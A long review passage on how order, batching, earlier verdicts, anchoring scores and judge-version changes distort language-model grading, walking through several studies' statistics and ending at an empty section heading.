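Some software sorts items to save time or to predict how long a job will take. *Custom Model Backend*, a documentation page for the language model testing tool lm-evaluation-harness, advises developers to process the longest inputs first because this improves estimates of the running time. If longer essays deserve higher marks, a plot of marks in this order will slope downwards. This can happen even when the model grades each essay in a separate call.

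Retries can change the mix of items at the end of a run. According to the guide to OpenAI's *Batch API*, a service for processing many separate requests, those that fail or remain unfinished after 24 hours go into a separate error file. If an analyst resubmits them and adds the new results to the end of the old file, the final stretch will consist entirely of items that failed the first time. If long or unusual items fail more often, that stretch will differ from the rest for reasons unrelated to the judge.

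Results can also come back in a different order from the requests. Pedro (2025) described such a case in a Microsoft forum post, *Strange cyclical pattern in output tokens with Python OpenAI batch submissions*. He had sent independent notes to a model through Microsoft's cloud service. The length of the replies rose steadily for about 100 notes, dropped sharply and then rose again, in a sawtooth pattern. Shuffling the notes before submission did not change the pattern.

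The service had returned the results in the order it finished them. According to the moderator who answered, it works through requests in blocks, which can look like periodic resets. The pattern disappeared once the results were put back in their original order. Shuffling the items beforehand could not have removed it, because the service reordered them afterwards. If these had been grades, and weaker work had received longer comments, the scores would have shown a sawtooth too.

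A restart can introduce further errors. In Temkit's main experiment, a full disk stopped the Qwen3 30B run partway through. He then accidentally started the recovery program twice, which produced 2,186 duplicate rows, all from the part of the run after the crash. The two copies of each row came from separate runs, so their verdicts could differ. The model showed a significant effect of conversation history when he kept the last copy of each row or chose one at random, but not when he kept the first.

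### A new judge partway through

The grading model may also change versions before a long run finishes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) measured how much difference this can make by giving the same research proposals, in fresh calls, to successive versions of three open-weight models.

Zhang and Yang tested the common assumption that newer judges are harsher, and found that a model being newer did not predict whether it would be stricter or more lenient. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on a small set of proposals chosen for testing, but only 0.11 stricter on a broader pool, where the difference could have been zero. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in its pool the same score, but it still wrote specific comments about each one, and its lists of defects separated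 sound proposals from flawed ones.

Suppose the switch from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 came halfway through a long series of items of equal quality. The average score would jump once, by about a third of a standard deviation. A straight line fitted to the whole series would show a gradual rise of about half a standard deviation from the first item to the last, and an analyst who looked only at that line could mistake the change of model for drift.

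A switch to a different judge affects the plot of scores by position only if later positions were also graded later. If a program finishes one conversation before starting the next, most conversations have the same judge throughout, and the switch appears as a batch effect. But some programs advance many conversations together, grading every first item before any second item. The switch then comes at the same position in all of them and looks like a position effect.

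The log may not show that the model changed. OpenAI allows only one model per input file, but a large run may use several files over several days, and the name in the log may stay the same when the model behind it changes. For example, "deepseek-chat" referred to DeepSeek V4 Flash when Temkit tested it.

Knowing when the switch happened would not be enough to correct the scores. Zhang and Yang converted the old version's scores into the new version's with a single formula, which corrected the average but removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores had changed. The two versions differed in how they scored proposals relative to one another, as well as in overall strictness.

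In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) call the problem of interpreting such changes "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". The new judge may be more accurate or have different biases, or the program may parse its replies differently. Some replacements have little effect on accuracy, which differed by at most 2.2 percentage points between successive releases of the MiniMax model. Scores could still shift, because two judges can be equally accurate while one is too lenient and the other too strict.

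The program that reads the model's replies can also create patterns in the scores. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, two models debated which of two answers was better. If the program could not read a reply after the first round, it kept the previous round's verdict. The logs did not record how often this happened, so the researchers could not tell how much the debate itself had changed the verdicts. A grading program that replaced unreadable replies with the previous item's score would make neighbouring scores more alike, which would look like assimilation.

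Temkit found a different fault in his own program, which checked for "no" before "yes" and so often counted hedged replies as rejections. A corrected version reclassified 1,643 replies from "no" to "yes". If hedged replies had been more common late in a batch, the original program would have made the judge seem to grow harsher.

### The sorted batches in *AMEL*

Temkit also tested whether judges bias themselves when they grade items one after another with their own earlier verdicts in the conversation. In this test, the order of the items alone could explain the result. He used three small models and three tasks: reviewing code, moderating comments and deciding whether meals were healthy. Each batch had 21 items, and he ran every combination ten times.

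The fixed-order batches began with seven clearly good items, followed by seven borderline ones and seven clearly bad ones. The rate of "no" verdicts rose from 0.07 near the start to 1.0 by position 14. In the main text, Temkit calls this "dramatic drift" and attributes it to the judge's own verdicts, which make the context increasingly biased as they accumulate.

Temkit counts positions from zero, and the clearly bad items begin at position 14. A steady judge would also reject these items. In an appendix, Temkit concedes that the design confounds the proposed mechanism with item difficulty, and that the late items might have received the same verdicts in fresh calls.

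The strength of the trend does not help decide between the explanations. Temkit reports a rank correlation of 0.86 between position and the rate of "no", but a perfectly steady judge could produce a similar figure. Its correlation would be 0.82 if it accepted the first 14 items and rejected the last seven, and 0.94 if it rejected the borderline items half the time.

Temkit compared these batches with balanced ones, which mixed items expected to get "yes" with items expected to get "no". The rate of "no" showed no significant trend in the balanced batches. He concludes that mixing the items stops the judge from settling into a pattern, and he also recommends balanced ordering to reduce drift in the summary in his code repository. But mixing also removes the correlation between position and quality, so the trend would have disappeared even if the judge had been steady.

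The comparison with fresh calls is more informative. Verdicts in the sorted, fixed-order batches differed from those in fresh calls by an average of only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was not statistically significant. In the balanced batches, which Temkit recommends, the average difference was 0.116. He interprets this as a general shift towards "no".

The small average difference does not rule out drift in the sorted batches, because early verdicts might have shifted towards "yes" and later ones towards "no", cancelling out in the average. But the final run of rejections is poor evidence for drift, since verdicts on clearly bad items barely changed with conversation history in his main experiment. Verdicts on the borderline items in the middle could have shifted more. The responses are public, so anyone can compare the verdict on each of these borderline items with its verdict in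 a fresh call.

### Complete batches in random order

Li and Ding's experiment avoids both dropout and sorting. Each of their 200 batches contained the same 30 research proposals in a random order, and the judge gave a verdict on every one, so no proposal was more likely to come late than early and no late verdicts were missing. A steady judge would therefore have the same acceptance rate at every position, apart from chance. Xie and Alanwar also used random batches of a fixed size, and verdicts still changed when the batches changed, so dropout and sorting cannot explain all the effects of batching.

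Even with complete random batches, a steady judge can appear to react to its previous verdict. Suppose it always accepts the same 21 of the 30 proposals. After it accepts one, the next is drawn from the other 29, of which it accepts 20, or 69.0%. After it rejects one, it accepts 21 of the other 29, or 72.4%. Its acceptance rate would therefore be 3.4 percentage points lower after an acceptance than after a rejection, which would look like a contrast effect even though no verdict had influenced another. Li and Ding's statistical model avoids this error because it estimates the quality of each proposal separately.

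## What earlier verdicts do to later ones

Each of the 30 proposals appears only once in a batch, so even a steady judge's acceptance rate can be 3.4 percentage points lower after an acceptance than after a rejection. Li and Ding found a gap almost twice as large when they looked for carry-over in real verdicts.

### The gap in Gemini's verdicts

Li and Ding ran their 200 shuffled batches on three judges: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each judge received the proposals in the same 200 orders and gave 6,000 verdicts.

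Gemini accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance. To see how much of this 6.4-point gap could be luck, the researchers resampled whole batches 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. The 95% interval ran from 3.9 to 8.9 points, and the acceptance rate was higher after a rejection in every resample. The gap also persisted across positions in the batch, so it does not come from a few unusual positions.

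A short calculation gives the largest gap that a steady judge can produce. Suppose the judge accepts item *v* with probability *p<sub>v</sub>*, whatever came before it. Let *m* be the average of these probabilities over the *V* items in the batch, and *s*² their variance. In a shuffled batch, two neighbours are equally likely to be any two different items, so the chance that the judge accepts both is the average of *p<sub>v</sub>p<sub>w</sub>* over all such pairs:

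*m*² − *s*² / (*V* − 1)

If neighbouring verdicts were unrelated, this chance would be *m*². The shortfall arises because an item can't be its own neighbour. Dividing the shortfall by *m*(1 − *m*) turns it into a difference between two acceptance rates:

rate after a rejection − rate after an acceptance = *s*² / [(*V* − 1) *m*(1 − *m*)]

The variance *s*² can't exceed *m*(1 − *m*), and it reaches that limit only when the judge always accepts some items and always rejects the rest. The gap is then 1/(*V* − 1) whatever the overall acceptance rate, which for 30 items is 1/29, or 3.4 points. If every item had the same chance of acceptance, *s*² and the gap would both be zero. Real judges fall between these extremes. For example, a judge that always accepts 15 of 30 proposals, never accepts five and accepts the other ten half the time would show a gap of 2.2 points.

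Gemini's gap exceeds the maximum of 3.4 points by 3.0 points, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 5.5. A steady judge is therefore a poor explanation for these verdicts, although the lower end of that interval is close to zero.

Differences in strictness between batches work in the opposite direction. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of items in half of its batches and 60% in the other half, and its earlier verdicts have no effect on later ones. An acceptance suggests a lenient batch, so the next item is more likely to be accepted too. The acceptance rate is 71.4% after an acceptance and 66.7% after a rejection. If Gemini's strictness varied between batches, the raw gap would understate the effect of its earlier verdicts on later ones.

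### Contrast in all three judges

Li and Ding's fitted model accounts for both complications by estimating a quality for each proposal and a strictness for each batch. In effect, it compares the verdicts a proposal gets after an acceptance with those the same proposal gets after a rejection. Over 200 batches, a proposal sometimes follows one and sometimes the other, depending largely on the shuffle.

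All three judges showed a contrast effect. The coefficient on the immediately preceding verdict was negative, so a judge that had just accepted a proposal was less likely to accept the next one. The number of earlier verdicts that mattered differed between judges, and the researchers chose it separately for each judge using standard model-selection criteria.

| Judge | Proposals accepted | Earlier verdicts in the model | Effect of an earlier acceptance, in log-odds |
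|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 1 | −0.529 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.5% | 3 | Negative for the last verdict, with a further effect three places back |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.7% | 3 | −1.055, −0.380 and −0.311 for one, two and three places back |

With Gemini, a borderline proposal with an even chance of acceptance after a rejection would have a 37% chance after an acceptance. With Claude, a proposal with an even chance after three rejections would have a 26% chance if the last of the three verdicts had been an acceptance, and a 15% chance if all three had been. These shifts are much larger than the raw gap suggests, because the raw gap is an average that includes many proposals so clearly good or bad that the same change in log-odds barely affects their chances.

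Strictness varied between batches, most of all for GPT-5.4-mini. A proposal with a 50% chance of passing in one of its typical batches would have about a 75% chance in a batch one standard deviation more lenient. For Gemini and Claude, the figure is about 66%.

A rough quota for acceptances is an alternative explanation that could account for part of the effect in Claude and GPT-5.4-mini. A judge with a quota of about two-thirds of the proposals might become stricter after several acceptances. But under a quota, an acceptance ten places back should affect the current verdict about as much as the most recent one does. Gemini's verdicts depended only on the previous verdict, and Claude's depended on it nearly three times as strongly as on the one before that.

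Li and Ding also checked whether the fitted models could predict new verdicts. They collected 100 more shuffled batches from each judge, used its fitted model to simulate verdicts for the same orders, and compared how often each combination of verdicts occurred one, two and three places apart. Of the 36 frequencies, 34 fell within the models' 95% prediction intervals. The two exceptions were for GPT-5.4-mini, at two and three places apart. All 12 of Gemini's frequencies fell within the intervals, including those two and three places apart, even though its fitted model uses only the previous verdict.

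The contrast is therefore stable for these judges on this task. Li and Ding warn against assuming that other tasks and judges show the same pattern.

### What *AMEL* measured

Temkit reports the opposite effect, assimilation, in a larger and more varied experiment, but the paper's definition of its main measure implies contrast. His abstract describes models as shifting "toward the conversation's prevailing polarity", and his data repository summarises the result as "Assimilation, not contrast".

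The experiment used 12 models and 84,088 calls. A judge graded one of 63 test items after a prewritten conversation in which it appeared to have already graded 5, 10, 20 or 50 others. The earlier verdicts were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit repeated each combination ten times and compared the answers with those from fresh calls. The three tasks were the same as in his sorted batches.

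He calculated a bias score for each comparison by subtracting the target answer's share in fresh calls from its share after the history. The target is "yes" after a mostly "yes" history, and "no" after a mostly "no" or balanced one. After a one-sided history, a positive score should therefore mean that the judge moved toward the majority answer, and a negative score that it moved away. The averages below come from the paper's first version, which covered 11 of the 12 models.

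| History | Reported score | Target answer | What the definition implies | What most of the text says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.107 | "No" | "Yes" rises by 10.7 points | The judge shifts towards "no" |
| Balanced | −0.097 | "No" | "Yes" rises by 9.7 points | The judge shifts towards "no" |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.049 | "Yes" | "Yes" rises by 4.9 points | The judge shifts towards "yes" |

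According to the definition, any history of grading makes "yes" more common, and a history of "no" verdicts does so most, which amounts to a general shift towards "yes" plus a contrast effect. The text's reading would be correct if the score had measured "yes" answers in all three conditions. A minus sign would then mean fewer "yes" answers, and the judges would have followed the history in both one-sided conditions. The averages alone can't show which formula the analysis program used.

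### Checking the sign

An appendix to the paper gives the raw counts for five borderline comments. In ten fresh calls per comment, GPT-4.1 Nano answered "no" every time when asked whether the comment was appropriate. After ten turns of mostly "no" verdicts, it answered "yes" all ten times for each comment, and the quoted replies confirm this. Temkit scores each of these changes as −1.00, whereas a score that tracked "yes" would have been +1.00. He chose these comments because their scores were the largest of their kind, so they don't show the typical size of the effect, but they do show that a negative score after mostly "no" verdicts means a shift towards "yes".

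Another experiment avoided the problem of interpreting replies by measuring the probabilities that GPT-4.1 Nano gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word. On the code-review items, the average probability of "yes" was 0.13 in fresh calls and rose after both kinds of one-sided history, including the mostly "no" one. This agrees with the definition and contradicts the text's interpretation. Temkit found the same kind of shift in Llama 3.2 3B.

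If "yes" starts with a probability of only about 0.13, "no" can gain at most about 13 points. Yet on the code-review items in the main experiment, a balanced history of 50 turns gave GPT-4.1 Nano a score of −0.30. A 30-point change is possible only if "no" became less common.

Temkit is inconsistent about the score's sign. Its section on assimilation and contrast follows the definition and says judges resist a history that conflicts with the item. It adds that they stay near the item's own evidence without overcorrecting past their original answer. But the score already measures the distance from the original answer, so a clearly negative average means they did move past it.

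One passage supports the text's usual reading. Temkit explains that his first program for reading replies overcounted "no" in fresh calls, which made the measured differences look smaller. By the paper's formula, the same error would have made a fall in "no" look larger. But this is his explanation of a change in the results, and it is weaker evidence than the counts and probabilities.

The direct evidence for the sign comes from two small models, mostly on code review. The averages for the other models probably use the same formula. Temkit's public file can settle the question because it records the kind of history and the judge's parsed answer for every call, so anyone can count the "yes" answers in each condition without using the bias score.

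### If the definition is right

The corrected sign would change several of the paper's other conclusions. Temkit reports that negative histories have a stronger effect than positive ones, 1.52 times as strong when he compares the same items. He suggests that models may be biased towards the word "no" or towards rejection. A general shift towards "yes" combined with contrast would produce the same imbalance. Contrast pushes towards "yes" after mostly "no" verdicts, which adds to the general shift, and towards "no" after mostly "yes" verdicts, which cancels part of it.

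The labels of individual models would also need rechecking. Temkit calls Qwen3 4B "contrarian" because its average score was positive while most other models' averages were negative. By the definition, a positive score after a one-sided history means the judge followed that history.

The pattern is clearest on the items that Temkit labelled ambiguous. In his statistical model of all 12 judges, the estimated share of "yes" verdicts on these items rose by about 21 percentage points after a mostly "no" history, 16 after a balanced one and 4 after a mostly "yes" one. Verdicts on clearly bad items hardly changed after balanced or mostly "yes" histories. This fits the log-odds picture, in which the same shift in log-odds changes the probability of "yes" much more for a borderline item than for a clear one.

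Some of the findings hold whichever direction the effect runs. In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item, kind of history and length, the judge's most common answer differed from the one it gave most often in fresh calls. The effect was also larger on items where the judge's answers had varied across fresh calls (0.36 standard deviations) than on items where it had always given the same answer (0.15). Context can therefore change hundreds of verdicts in a grading run, even if nobody knows in which direction.

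### Good passages make the next ones look worse

Contrast had already appeared in older models. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked models to grade passages from search results from 0 to 3 on how well each answered a query. The ten queries came from a standard test collection with human labels.

Each batch ended with passages that human assessors had labelled 2. The researchers put either highly relevant passages (labelled 3) or irrelevant ones (labelled 0) before them, and compared the scores of the same later passages in the two batches. The later passages were in the same positions both times, so a position effect can't explain the difference.

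GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and the smaller Llama 2 model all gave the later passages lower scores after highly relevant ones. With four passages in each part, GPT-4o's scores averaged 1.08 after good passages and 1.67 after poor ones, calculated from the results for each query. With eight in each part, the averages were 1.29 and 2.06, a difference of more than a quarter of the scale. On the query about a flea's life cycle, the same passages got 1.01 after good ones and 2.11 after poor ones.

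The size of the difference depended on the query, and for one query the direction changed. When the query asked for Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, GPT-4o gave slightly higher scores after good passages in two of the three batch layouts. The larger Llama 2 model showed a contrast of 0.39 points in the shortest batches and no clear difference when the later part had eight passages instead of four. When both parts had eight passages, its scores were 0.05 points higher after good passages. This reversal was barely significant (*p* = 0.049) and far smaller than the contrast in the short batches, so it is weak evidence that longer batches produce assimilation.

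Chen and colleagues compared two extreme histories, one of good passages and one of poor ones, but included no calls with an empty history as a baseline. Their results therefore show that earlier passages affected later scores, but not whether good passages lowered them, poor ones raised them, or both.

In a follow-up, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the effect by instructing the judge models to imitate a personality, such as an agreeable or a neurotic person. They tested ten personalities on GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models, using 49 queries. For each personality, they counted how many of eight batch layouts showed a smaller gap between the two histories than with no personality.

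The results varied widely between models. High agreeableness reduced the gap in all eight layouts for both Llama models and in none for GPT-3.5. Low neuroticism reduced it in six of eight for every model, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because an instruction with no effect would reduce the gap about half the time by chance, and with ten instructions to choose from, some should do well by luck.

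The measure uses the absolute difference between the two averages, so it doesn't distinguish contrast from assimilation. It also ignores accuracy, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. A judge that gave every passage a 2 would show no carry-over effect, even though its scores would be useless.

### Showing a judge an earlier score

An earlier score can also reach a judge as a plain number. This often happens when a program sends work back for revision and regrades it with the old score still in the record. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such a number affects the new grade.

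The researchers had eight judges score 20 texts of moderate to good quality from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In some calls the judge saw only the task, the text and the marking criteria. In others the prompt added that the text was a revision. In the rest it also gave the attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random between 0 and 3.99. They never changed the text, and they did not tell the judges that the score was random. They attempted 100 calls for each combination of text, judge and prompt version at each of four temperature settings, or 192,000 calls in total.

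Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when the prompt included an earlier score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. For three of the open models, the average change was less than 0.1 points, and for one of these, Llama 3.1 8B, it could have been zero. Pass rates fell substantially for some judges, by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 for GPT-4.1.

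The researchers call this anchoring, after the human tendency to adjust an estimate towards a number seen beforehand. The size of a simple anchoring effect should depend on that number. Suppose a judge would normally give a text 4.2 but moves a tenth of the way towards the earlier score. An earlier score of 0.2 would lower the text's score by 0.4 points, but an earlier 3.7 would lower it by only 0.05. When Kapetanovic and colleagues examined the probabilities that selected judges gave to each score, they found instead that adding the record changed the probabilities markedly, while changing the number within it made comparatively little difference. This pattern was clearest for GPT-4.1.

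This suggests that the judge reacts mainly to being told that the text has failed before. The experiment can't separate the effect of the score from that of the rest of the record, because the prompts with a score also listed the attempt number. It also can't show whether a high earlier score would raise the new one, because every earlier score was below the pass mark.

The researchers also tested labels instead of scores, using company data that people had already labelled. When the record contained a wrong earlier label, judges that had been right without it switched to the wrong label in about 10% of cases. In a test of one judge on one numerical scoring task, neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor warning the judge to disregard the record reduced the effect.

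### Verdict, quality and number

These experiments each change something different in what a judge sees before it gives a verdict. Suppose a judge has just rejected a weak essay. That essay is still in the context and may lower the standard of comparison, making the next essay look better. This effect, called contrast, could occur even if the judge had not yet given a verdict on the weak essay.

The word "reject" in the context may also have an effect of its own. Language models learn from text in which patterns tend to continue, and Temkit cites earlier research in which models favoured whichever label was most common among the examples in a prompt. A run of rejections could therefore make another rejection more likely, which would be assimilation. But a model may have learned that a list of verdicts is usually mixed, in which case a run of rejections would make an acceptance more likely.

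An earlier score for the same text looks like evidence about that text. A human examiner who learned that a colleague had failed an essay might reasonably read it more critically. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment, the score was random, so it carried no information about the text, but the judge could not detect this. In a batch, the earlier scores belong to other items, so this justification for changing a verdict does not apply.

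Most of the experiments change the earlier verdict and the earlier item's quality together.

| Experiment | What differed before the graded item | Did earlier verdicts and quality change together? | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Ding | Proposals in random order and the judge's verdicts on them | Yes, since better proposals win more often | Contrast |
| Temkit | Items with prewritten verdicts that were always correct | Yes, completely | Contrast and a shift towards "yes", if the definition holds |
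| Chen, Liu and colleagues | Good or poor passages and the judge's scores for them | Yes | Mostly contrast |
| Kapetanovic and colleagues | A record with a random earlier score for the same text | No, the text stayed the same | Lower scores, the only direction tested |

Li and Ding's model controls for the quality of the proposal being graded but not the quality of the previous one, so its coefficient for the previous verdict includes any effect of the previous proposal's quality. Temkit lists the same problem as a limitation. In his histories, every "no" follows a bad item and every "yes" follows a good one, so we can't tell from his results whether the judge reacted to the earlier verdicts or to the earlier items.

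The combined effect of an earlier proposal and its verdict can hide a verdict effect that works in the opposite direction. Suppose a good proposal lowers the next proposal's log-odds of acceptance by 0.9, while seeing the word "accept" raises them by 0.4. If the judge accepted every good proposal and no others, an analyst would measure a contrast effect of 0.5. But replacing "accept" with "reject" in the history, while keeping the proposals the same, would lower the next proposal's chances, so the effect of the verdict itself is assimilation.

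Deleting the earlier verdicts from the conversation but keeping the items should help remove the effect if the verdicts cause it, but would do little if the items do. Both seem to matter in at least some open models, since Xie and Alanwar changed later decisions by swapping only the verdicts and also by swapping only the texts.

Separate effects might also explain why the direction sometimes varies. A judge that compares items closely would show more contrast, and one that tends to repeat its own answers would show more assimilation. The balance could differ between models, tasks and layouts, and the larger Llama 2 model's results may be an example. This is a guess, because none of these experiments measured the two effects separately in the same judge.

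### People who decide one case after another

People show contrast too. Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. In all three groups, a decision in one direction made the next one less likely to go the same way, for reasons unrelated to the merits of the cases. The baseball data are especially useful because cameras record where each pitch crosses the plate, so the researchers could compare an umpire's calls on pitches in nearly the same place, much as Li and Ding compare a proposal with itself.

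The economists attribute the pattern mainly to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that runs of similar outcomes are unlikely, so the next outcome should differ. The effect was stronger after longer runs, as the fallacy predicts. Claude's verdicts show a similar pattern, since each acceptance among the last three lowers the chance of another. But the economists could not completely rule out that people were comparing each case with the one before. Strong cases usually get favourable decisions, so the two explanations are hard to separate, as they are for the judges' verdicts.

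Studies of human relevance grading have found that earlier documents can push later scores either away from their own level or toward it. Chen, Liu and colleagues recount that Scholer and others found that people who first saw documents of low relevance gave later ones higher scores. Shokouhi and others found that a highly relevant first document raised the score of the second. In the Israeli parole data, an approval was more likely after another approval, though the way officials grouped the cases could have caused that.

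The human findings suggest what to look for in language models, but they don't reliably predict what a given model will do. *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* compares judgments made as each piece of evidence arrives with judgments made only at the end. In people, the timing affects whether early or late evidence counts for more. Many of the language models tested diverged from the human pattern, and newer models showed stronger order effects than their predecessors. Timing differs in the same way between a turn-by-turn conversation and a prompt that lists every item before asking for verdicts, so a carry-over effect measured in one layout may not hold in the other.

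## What position and context length do by themselves

A judge may grade the twentieth item differently simply because it is the twentieth, whatever the first nineteen were. This is hard to test because, by the twentieth item, the judge usually has more text in its context and has already given nineteen verdicts. The item's position, the number of tokens and the number of earlier verdicts could each change the score.

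### Separating place, tokens and verdicts

In a turn-by-turn conversation, all three increase together. When the prompt lists every item first, the context grows only by the short verdicts, but the distance between an item and its verdict gets shorter for later items. With 25 items of 100 tokens each and five-token verdicts, the first item is 2,400 tokens of other items away from its verdict, and the last is only 120 tokens of earlier verdicts away.

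The table shows some ways an experimenter can change one quantity at a time for the twentieth item of a batch. The last row shows a common comparison that changes all three.

| Change to the run | Place | Tokens in the context | Earlier verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add irrelevant text to the instructions | Same | More | Same |
| List all items, but ask for the twentieth verdict first | Same | About the same | 0 instead of 19 |
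| Replace the graded turns with factual questions of equal length | Same | Same | 0 instead of 19 |
| List all items, always ask about one item first, and move it along the list | Changes | Same | 0 throughout |
| Lengthen a graded history from 5 turns to 50 | 6th to 51st | More | 5 to 50 |

Xie and Alanwar made the second change by editing their judges' output. They put an item thirteenth or last in a 25-item list and made the judge give its verdict on that item first. This changed 6–22% of decisions on harmful comments and short student answers. The item's place and almost all the tokens were the same, so the earlier verdicts must have affected the decisions. Another edit kept the verdicts but replaced the text of every other item with a dash, which changed 12–41% of decisions. This removed the other items' content as well as their tokens, so it can't show the effect of length alone.

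Pipal and colleagues tested length more cleanly, by padding the instructions. Asking for 25 variables per tweet instead of one lowered accuracy by 1.6–6.1 percentage points for seven of their eight models, and by 15.5 points for GPT-5-nano. The longer codebook might have caused the drop, since the instructions grew to about 5,700 tokens, compared with 2,300 for four variables. To check, the researchers wrote a four-variable prompt and padded it to 5,700 tokens with background on content moderation. Every model performed about as well as with the short four-variable prompt, so the extra judgments caused nearly all of the drop. But the padding added only 3,400 tokens, which is a mild test for models that accept far longer inputs.

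### The first verdict

Position has the clearest effect at the start of the batch. In Li and Ding's model, the term for the first position differed greatly between judges. They used the coefficients for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to calculate how often each judge would accept proposals of equal quality in a batch of six.

| Place in the batch | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
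| 1 | 65.8% | 91.0% |
| 2 | 69.5% | 41.9% |
| 3 | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| 4 | 69.1% | 50.8% |
| 5 | 69.1% | 51.5% |
| 6 | 69.1% | 51.3% |

Claude's first-place coefficient is +1.879 in log-odds, so a proposal with an even chance of acceptance after a run of rejections would have an 87% chance if it opened the batch. The acceptance rate is low in second place because the second proposal nearly always follows an acceptance, and Claude is stricter after an acceptance. An analyst who saw only the rates by position might mistake this carry-over for an effect of second place itself.

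Gemini's profile is nearly flat because two effects almost cancel. Its coefficient is −0.528 for the first place and −0.529 for following an acceptance, so it treats an opening proposal about as strictly as one that follows an acceptance. Most later proposals do follow an acceptance, so the opening one is only slightly less likely to be accepted. The difference of three or four points could also be chance, because each judge gave only 200 first verdicts, one per batch, which leaves a sampling error of about three points. Li and Ding found clear support only for the effect of Gemini's previous verdict.

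These percentages come from the fitted model, not from raw counts. The model has no term for later positions, so it could not show a gradual slope even if the judges' grades had one. The flat stretch from the third position onwards is therefore partly an assumption.

The direction of the first-item effect may also depend on the task and layout. If Temkit's bias score follows its definition, an average judge in his experiment would be strictest on its first item, whereas Claude Haiku was most lenient on its first proposal. If a program always grades a file in the same order, the same item comes first every time, so repeating the run will not reveal the effect.

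### Later places

Xie and Alanwar's random batches give an estimate of how much place matters in the rest of a list. Each item was regraded with all new neighbours, sometimes in its old place and sometimes in a random new one. If place had no effect, both kinds of regrading would change the same share of decisions. Across five models and two tasks, the share that changed was only 0.7–2.3 percentage points lower when items kept their place. For example, Gemma-4 changed 13.0% of its decisions on harmful comments when both place and neighbours changed, and 10.8% when only the neighbours did.

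The effect of position is small but probably real. On the scale of the underlying scores, position accounted for 9–32% of the difference between two random batches, and the estimate was clearly above zero in nine of the ten combinations of model and task. The order of the neighbouring items accounted for 42–69%.

Even these figures may overstate the position effect, because Xie and Alanwar's measure also counts cases where the same position helps one item and hurts another. Those opposing effects would not appear in a plot of average scores by position.

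### Five turns or fifty

Temkit's results suggest that verdicts don't worsen steadily as the context fills up. A history of 50 graded items had almost the same effect as a history of five. The correlation between history length and bias score was −0.001, and the fitted bias score changed by only 0.00004 per turn.

The pooled correlation could hide a general drift towards "yes", because the bias score's target answer depends on the history, so such a drift would raise some scores and lower others. But the correlations within each kind of history were also tiny: 0.014 after mostly "no" verdicts, 0.034 after mostly "yes" verdicts and −0.055 after balanced ones. Only the last was statistically significant. A longer history means a later position, more tokens and more previous verdicts, so unless their effects cancel, none of the three matters much between five and 50 turns in this experiment.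 Temkit tested no histories shorter than five turns, so the shift might already be complete after one turn.

The result did not fully replicate when Temkit measured the probability of "yes" as the first word instead of counting answers. For GPT-4.1 Nano, the probabilities after five and 50 turns were similar, with borderline differences. For Llama 3.2 3B, the average probability of "yes" on code-review items was 0.14 in fresh calls and rose after five turns. Between five and 50 turns, it rose by another 0.04 after mostly "no" histories and 0.13 after mostly "yes" ones, and both increases were highly significant. Temkit still concludes that most of the shift comes within the first five turns for both models, although length continues to matter for Llama after that.

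Xie and Alanwar's tests of batch size show a similar early jump. With only five items in a prompt, 9–16% of decisions differed from single-item grading, compared with 12–23% with 50 items. Shrinking a batch from 50 items to five would therefore leave most of these differences.

### Moving the one-sided turns

Temkit also asked whether early or recent verdicts bias a model more. He put five turns from a mostly "no" history at the start of a 50-turn conversation, at the end, or spread throughout it. The other 45 turns had balanced verdicts. GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B then graded code-review items. The average bias scores were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38, with no significant difference between them (*p* = 0.91). He concludes that five biased turns have the same effect anywhere in the conversation.

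The experiment doesn't show that the five one-sided turns had any effect. On the same items, 50 balanced turns with no one-sided stretch gave scores of −0.30 for GPT-4.1 Nano and −0.45 for Llama, an average of about −0.38. Adding five one-sided turns did not change that average. If those turns had no effect, moving them would make no difference. A better test would start with a history whose effect clearly differs from that of a balanced one, and then vary its position.

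### Grading turns and factual questions

With the balanced history, the judge could have been responding to having graded other items or merely to being in the middle of a conversation. To separate these explanations, Temkit replaced the 50 balanced grading turns with 50 factual questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France.

| Model | Bias score after 50 balanced grading turns | Bias score after 50 factual turns |
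|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | −0.30 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.18 |

A long conversation alone had little effect on GPT-4.1 Nano, whose remaining shift could be due to chance (*p* = 0.20). Llama's remaining shift was clear but less than half the size of the original. Most of the shift therefore came from the grading.

Temkit attributes the larger effect to the history's polarity, meaning its lean towards "yes" or "no". That can't be the explanation when the history has equal numbers of each. Unlike the factual turns, the grading turns contained code and verdicts on it, and either could be responsible. They probably contained more tokens too, since a code sample is usually longer than a question about a capital city. Padding the factual questions to the same length would remove that difference. The test covered only two small models and 21 items.

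### Several scores for one text

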